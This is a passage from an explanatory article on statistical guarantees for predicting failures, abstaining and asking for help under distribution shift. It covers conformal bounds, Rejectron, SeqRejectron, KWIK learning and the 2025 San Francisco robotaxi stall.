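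*Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback* (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone, 2026) shows that the usual guarantee also depends on perfect feedback about past errors, and proposes ways to filter or compensate for wrong labels. If the owner relied on an AI judge that labeled failures as successes, the method would count correct alarms as false ones and raise the threshold when it should not.

### When the alarm has never missed a failure

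Suppose an alarm with a fixed threshold has caught all n failures in a test. If its true miss rate is p and the failures are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5% gives a 95% upper limit on the miss rate:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

| Failures tested, none missed | 95% upper limit on the miss rate | Attempts needed if 2% fail |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 1,500 |
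| 59 | 5% | 2,950 |
| 299 | 1% | 14,950 |

If one attempt in a thousand fails, collecting 299 failures takes about 300,000 attempts. In Farid and colleagues' real flights, the predictors caught all 11 failures across the two settings, which is compatible with a miss rate of up to 24%.

Luo and colleagues point out that catching 30 out of 30 failures doesn't prove a miss rate below 5%, yet conformal calibration can guarantee 5% with 30 failures. Both statements are correct because the guarantee covers the average miss rate over many calibrations, not the miss rate of each one. If many owners each set their threshold at the lowest of their own 30 failure scores, their miss rates would average 1/31, or 3.2%, but one owner in twenty would have a miss rate above 9.5%.

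The calculation also assumes that the tested failures are independent and come from the same distribution as the failures that occur in use. If 299 failures all come from ten chores, they provide much weaker evidence about an eleventh. If a predictor met some standard on each of 13 randomly chosen tasks, up to 21% of all such tasks could still fall short of it, at 95% confidence. Testing a predictor on 299 dropped plates would also provide no guarantee about a different kind of failure, such as a robot smoothly watering the wrong plant.

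The table lists what each guarantee needs and what would invalidate it.

| Guarantee | Assumption | Error it bounds | What voids it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold from successes | New successes are exchangeable with the recorded ones | Average false-alarm rate | A task, condition or policy update that changes the scores |
| Threshold from failures | New failures are exchangeable with the recorded ones | Average miss rate | A new type of failure |
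| Ranking of tasks | The new task is exchangeable with the labelled tasks | Chance that the new task exceeds a chosen error limit | Choosing the new task in a different way |
| PAC-Bayes bound | Environments are independent draws from one distribution | Total error, or misses and false alarms separately, with high confidence | Environments from another distribution |
| Weighted calibration | Covariate shift, overlap and a known density ratio | Average rate under the new conditions | Wrong weights, or a relevant feature missing from the inputs |
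| Penalty for departure from exchangeability | A known limit on how far the score distributions differ | Average rate plus a penalty | A difference larger than the assumed limit |
| Online updating | Accurate labels after each attempt | Long-run average of one error rate | Wrong labels, or alarms that prevent labelling |
| No misses in n failures | Independent failures from the same distribution as in use | Miss rate, up to about 3/n at 95% confidence | Failures from too few tasks, or a new type of failure |

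## Can an agent stay safe by stopping or asking where its feedback runs out?

All of these guarantees can fail for a task that differs from the labelled ones in some unknown way. But the robot can stop or ask its owner what to do instead of attempting such a task, and then it doesn't matter whether it would have failed. Several theorems show that an agent can stay safe this way even when its surroundings change arbitrarily, provided that stopping is harmless and help is available. However, an agent may stop nearly every time if its tasks are very different from those it has feedback on.

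### Answering only where the labels help

Any prediction about the robot's work at night was wrong in one of the two worlds that fit the owner's daytime labels. If her predictor declines to predict at night and the robot then stays idle, there are no errors in either world. The impossibility results apply to a learner that has to answer everywhere, so they don't rule out one that may decline and only has to be right where it answers.

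Declining everywhere would also prevent all errors, so a useful guarantee has to limit refusals too. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, combine both requirements. If P is the distribution of the training inputs and Q the distribution in use, they want

share of P that the learner refuses + share of Q that it answers wrongly ≤ ε.

The limit on refusals applies to P because no fixed limit is possible on Q. If the new inputs from Q have nothing in common with the old ones from P, refusing them all may be the right response. The refusal rate on Q is at most the rate on P plus the total variation distance between P and Q. For example, with 2% refusals on P and a distance of 0.3, the learner refuses at most 32% of inputs in use.

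The method needs unlabelled inputs from Q. Suppose the robot fails only within one unknown range of brightness, and all of the owner's labelled attempts succeeded. The range must then lie in a gap between two of her brightness readings, but it could be any gap. If her predictor refused in every gap, it would refuse almost every new reading, even under the old conditions. If it never refused, it could be wrong about most readings in a new home, because the light there might fall mostly in the gap where the robot fails. With unlabelled readings from the new home, the predictor can refuse in any gap that contains more than, say, five of them and predict success everywhere else. The predictor then makes at most five errors on these readings, because the bad range lies within a single gap.

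Goldwasser and colleagues extend this idea to other kinds of rules with an algorithm called Rejectron. It trains a classifier on the labels, then searches for a rival classifier that agrees with it on every labelled example but disagrees on many of the new inputs. Rejectron refuses the inputs on which the two disagree, and repeats the search on the rest until no rival disagrees on more than a small share of the new inputs. If the true rule belongs to the class that Rejectron searches, it is one of the possible rivals, so the classifier can't be wrong on more than that small share.

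With n labelled and n unlabelled examples, the refusal rate on P is at most ε* and the error rate on Q at most 2ε*, with probability at least 1 − δ, where

ε* = √(8d ln(2n) / n) + 8 ln(16/δ) / n.

The VC dimension d measures how flexible the class of rules is. For d = 10 and 100,000 examples of each kind, the limits at 95% confidence are about 10% refusals and 20% errors.

This holds for any Q, but it assumes that the same rule gives the right answer in both settings and depends only on visible inputs. The assumption fails if, for example, the camera can't show which glasses are wet. If even the best rule in the class is wrong on a small share η of inputs, no method can guarantee that refusals and errors together stay below the order of √η. For η = 1%, that is around 10%. Goldwasser and colleagues also warn against using the method where the training data leave out a group of people, because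 the refusals would fall mostly on that group, and they would rather collect better data.

### The price of declining

Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, return to Chow's approach and give each refusal a fixed cost α, while an error costs 1. Their method considers every rule that fits the labels and chooses refusals so that the cost on the new inputs is as low as possible under the least favourable of these rules. The expected cost per input is then at most

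α × (total variation distance between P and Q) + 2d log₂(3n) / n.

Suppose 10% of the inputs in use are of a kind that never appears in the labelled data, and the rest resemble the labelled inputs. The distance is then 0.1. If asking the owner incurs a twentieth of the loss of an error, with d and n as before, the bound is 0.005 + 0.0036, or about 0.009. Someone who knew exactly which inputs were new could refuse only those, for a loss of 0.005, so not knowing which they are adds little to the bound.

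If a task doesn't overlap with the labelled ones at all, the distance is 1 and the bound is slightly more than α, the penalty for refusing every time. The owner avoids serious mistakes but has no guarantee that the robot will do any of the work.

### Stopping partway through a task

A robot makes a series of decisions, and each one affects what it encounters next. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends Rejectron to this case with SeqRejectron. The robot gets recordings of an expert doing the task in a training environment, which show the states the expert encountered and the actions taken. It also gets recordings of the same expert in the new environment, but these show only the states. The robot has to learn a policy and a rule for when to stop. It should rarely stop in the training environment, and in the new one it should do almost as well as the expert until it stops.

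Suppose the owner has shown the robot that white plates go into the dishwasher and copper pans don't. Three policies fit her demonstrations:

| Object | A: dishwasher unless copper | B: dishwasher only if white | C: dishwasher unless a pan |
|---|---|---|---|
| White plate (demonstrated) | Dishwasher | Dishwasher | Dishwasher |
| Copper pan (demonstrated) | By hand | By hand | By hand |
| Purple plate | Dishwasher | By hand | Dishwasher |
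| Steel pan | Dishwasher | By hand | By hand |
| White enamel pan | Dishwasher | Dishwasher | By hand |

The robot follows policy A and uses other policies that fit the demonstrations as validators. It stops as soon as a validator would act differently. If it comes across a white plate, a purple plate and a steel pan in that order, validator B makes it stop at the purple plate. With only C as a validator, the robot would load the purple plate and stop only at the steel pan, which would be too late if the owner follows B.

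The recordings from the new home help determine which validators the robot needs. If they contain white enamel pans, it needs both B and C. Otherwise, B stops the robot at least as early as C every time, so C is unnecessary. Using every policy that fits the demonstrations would be safer but could make the robot stop constantly, because a large set of policies usually includes some that differ from A in almost any new state. Goel and colleagues prove that a small set is enough. For any ρ, the algorithm can randomly draw sets of at most 1/ρ validators (rounded up) that stop the robot too late on at most a share ρ of the recordings on average, whichever policy is the expert's.

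### How many demonstrations are enough?

The main theorem covers a finite set Π of deterministic policies that includes the expert's. With m demonstrations and n recordings, and with probability at least 1 − δ, the robot stops in at most a share Z/m of runs in the training environment. In the new environment, its expected extra cost before stopping, compared with the expert, is at most

C × (η + √(2ηZ/n) + 3Z/n), where Z = (⌈log₂(5/δ)⌉ × ⌈2/η⌉ + 1) × ln|Π| + ln(5/δ).

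Here C is the highest possible cost of a whole run, and η is a tolerance the engineer chooses. The formula omits a computational error that the algorithm can make as small as desired.

When m = n, a corollary shows that the stopping rate and the extra cost as a share of C are both at most 6 × √(6k ln|Π| / n), where k = ⌈log₂(5/δ)⌉. For a million policies and 95% confidence, k is 7 and ln|Π| is about 13.8. Lowering the bound to 10% then requires about 2.1 million demonstrations and the same number of recordings.

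This number is sufficient but not necessary, because it comes from the corollary's simplified version of a worst-case bound. Setting η to 0.04 in the theorem reduces it to about 49,000 demonstrations and 470,000 recordings. Goel and colleagues prove that the corollary's rate is the best possible up to logarithmic factors, but many real cases will be easier than the worst case. Their experiments used 30 demonstrations.

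The recordings are the harder requirement for the owner, because somebody has to do the chores in the new home while the robot watches. For a task such as watering plants, the policies that fit her earlier demonstrations may disagree at the first step, and the robot would then stop immediately. The theorem allows this because it limits stopping only in the training environment.

### Handing over in simulation

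The experiments used an approximate version of SeqRejectron in five simulated environments, and the expert took over when the learner stopped. In Pendulum, the new environment had a heavier pendulum. In BipedalWalker, a two-legged robot lost 60% of its motor torque. The three Atari games switched to a harder mode. A learner that never stops scores lower than the expert, and the middle column shows how much of that gap this method closed.

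| Environment | Gap closed in the new environment | Runs handed over in the training environment |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 99.8% | 2.4% |
| Crazy Climber | 98% | 6.2% |
| Freeway | 89% | 2.4% |
| Space Invaders | 61% | 3.5% |
| BipedalWalker | 51% | 1.6% |

The researchers used only the training environment to choose how readily the learner stops, so these results didn't depend on labels from the new environment. Choosing the validators carefully mattered less than the theory suggests. It clearly beat selecting policies at random in Pendulum, but the two methods performed about equally well in the other four environments.

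The validators' ability to disagree in unfamiliar states mattered more. Policies trained on the same demonstrations often make the same guesses in states those demonstrations don't cover. In BipedalWalker, validators that were near-copies of the learner closed only 16% of the gap. The 51% in the table comes from validators that the researchers also trained to disagree with the learner on the recordings.

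The method did little when the new conditions didn't lead to unfamiliar states. In BipedalWalker, it closed only 11–14% of the gap with a milder loss of torque or added wind. It closed none of the gap after a single shove at the start of a run, because the later states looked much like those in the training environment. In Space Invaders, with one version of the expert, handing over late led to lower scores than not handing over at all.

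### Learning from the answers

The agent described so far learns nothing when it stops. If it can ask for the right answer, each question also reduces the need for later ones. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) formalized this as KWIK learning in *Knows What It Knows*. Inputs arrive one at a time, in an order that an adversary may choose. For each input, the learner must either give an accurate answer or say "I don't know" and receive the right one. It fails if it gives a single inaccurate answer, and it may say "I don't know" only up to a fixed number of times.

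The simplest KWIK algorithm for a finite set of hypotheses resembles the use of validators. It makes a prediction only when all the remaining hypotheses agree. Otherwise it requests the correct answer, which rules out at least one hypothesis, so the number of requests is at most the number of hypotheses minus one. In the paper's example, one patron of a bar starts a fight whenever he is there, unless another patron, the peacemaker, is there too. With ten patrons, there are 10 × 9 = 90 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker, so the owner can predict every fight after at most 89 requests. Learning the outcome for each group of patrons separately could take 1,024 requests.

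This guarantee needs no similarity between old and new inputs, but the true rule has to be among the hypotheses. The learner may also have to ask a very large number of questions. Suppose an outcome occurs only when certain yes-or-no features are all present. With n features, a learner that is allowed to guess can find the rule with at most n + 1 mistakes. A KWIK learner may need on the order of 2^(n/2) questions, or about a million for 40 features. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (2010) examines the middle ground, where the learner makes a few mistakes so that it can ask fewer questions.

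### When a mistake is irreversible

Allowing a few mistakes is reasonable only if the agent can recover from them. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies agents for which one mistake may be irreparable. The agent can ask a mentor, who shows what they would do in the current situation. The goal is to avoid catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor over the whole period, while asking less and less often.

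To use old advice in a new situation, the agent relies on an assumption called local generalization. Let μ(x, a) be the probability that action a avoids a catastrophe in situation x. For any two situations x and x′,

|μ(x, advice for x) − μ(x, advice for x′)| ≤ L × distance(x, x′).

If L is 0.2 and the situations are 0.1 apart, following the old advice changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most two percentage points. Like the smoothness assumption for failure rates, this bound depends on a suitable measure of distance. For example, spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray probably carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, the two spots would have to be far apart under a suitable measure.

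Local generalization alone isn't enough to prevent catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, any agent that asks in a shrinking share of situations is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible inputs into many small sections, where advice about one reveals nothing about the others. The agent never asks about most sections, so it has to guess there. Each wrong guess carries only a small risk, but the risks add up over a long period.

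The result is better if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an agent could learn with few mistakes under ordinary conditions. The algorithm learns to imitate the mentor and proposes an action in each situation. It asks the mentor unless the situation is close enough to an earlier one in which it asked and the mentor chose that action. Imitation keeps the number of mistakes low, and asking in unfamiliar situations keeps the risk of each mistake low. As the agent runs for longer, both the added probability of catastrophe and the share of situations in which it asks approach zero.

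An agent could avoid many catastrophes by doing nothing useful, so its reward matters too. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) shows that the same approach also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor, even if some actions have permanent effects and the agent can never start again. But this can take a very long time. If n numbers describe each situation, the upper limit on questions over T steps grows like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Ignoring constant factors, this is 18% of a million steps for n = 3, 53% for n = 10 and 93% for n = 100. Plaut and colleagues expect that starting with a set of recorded examples could greatly reduce the number of questions.

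The algorithm also has to measure similarity perfectly. This amounts to having a perfect novelty detector, and the detectors in the robot experiments were far from perfect. The mentor also has to be available whenever the agent asks.

### When 1,500 robotaxis stall

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to almost a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's robotaxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm their choice. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many cars asked at once that a backlog formed, and the delays added to the congestion. Waymo then paused the service and told the cars to pull over.

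SFCTA, San Francisco's transportation authority, gives a more critical account. It reports that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes, and that people had to retrieve vehicles manually in at least 63 cases. One ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. Robotaxis also blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut.

Stopping was therefore not a safe fallback for these cars. A car parked at the kerb does little harm, but one stopped in a traffic lane can block an ambulance. A household robot that freezes while tilting a watering can will keep pouring water onto the floor, so it needs to set the can upright first. The fallback is also an action, and it has to work in situations where the agent has no feedback.

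The theorems also treat the harm from stopping as fixed or zero. In San Francisco, it rose with the number of robotaxis that stopped. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, points out that some blocked others, so workers might have had to free them in a particular order. Freeing them in order is difficult for a system that treats each car's request separately.

Help can arrive late when many vehicles ask for it at once. Waymo had about 70 remote assistance workers on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles in February 2026 (Waymo, 2026). Suppose each vehicle asks for help once every two hours and each request takes a minute. Then 25 requests arrive per minute on average, which 70 workers can easily handle. But if 1,500 vehicles ask at the same moment, the last one waits about 21 minutes, even with no other requests. The rate and duration are invented. None of the seven companies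 that answered Senator Edward Markey's questions disclosed how often their remote workers intervene, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

An average request rate would be a poor guide because requests are not independent. One change in conditions can put a whole fleet in situations its feedback doesn't cover, and agents that reliably recognize unfamiliar situations will then all ask at the same time. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the problem appeared to be an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

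A prompt answer can also be wrong. All seven companies said their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but Senator Markey's office notes that a federal investigation of a Waymo incident casts doubt on this. The guarantee from Plaut and colleagues compares the agent with its mentor, so it offers little protection if the mentor gives bad advice.

Waymo has since begun giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark intersections more decisively. This is better than just making them ask for help less often, because a car cannot reliably infer a regional power cut from a single dark traffic light. It prepares the cars for the next power cut, but a different kind of disruption could still cause many of them to ask for help at once.
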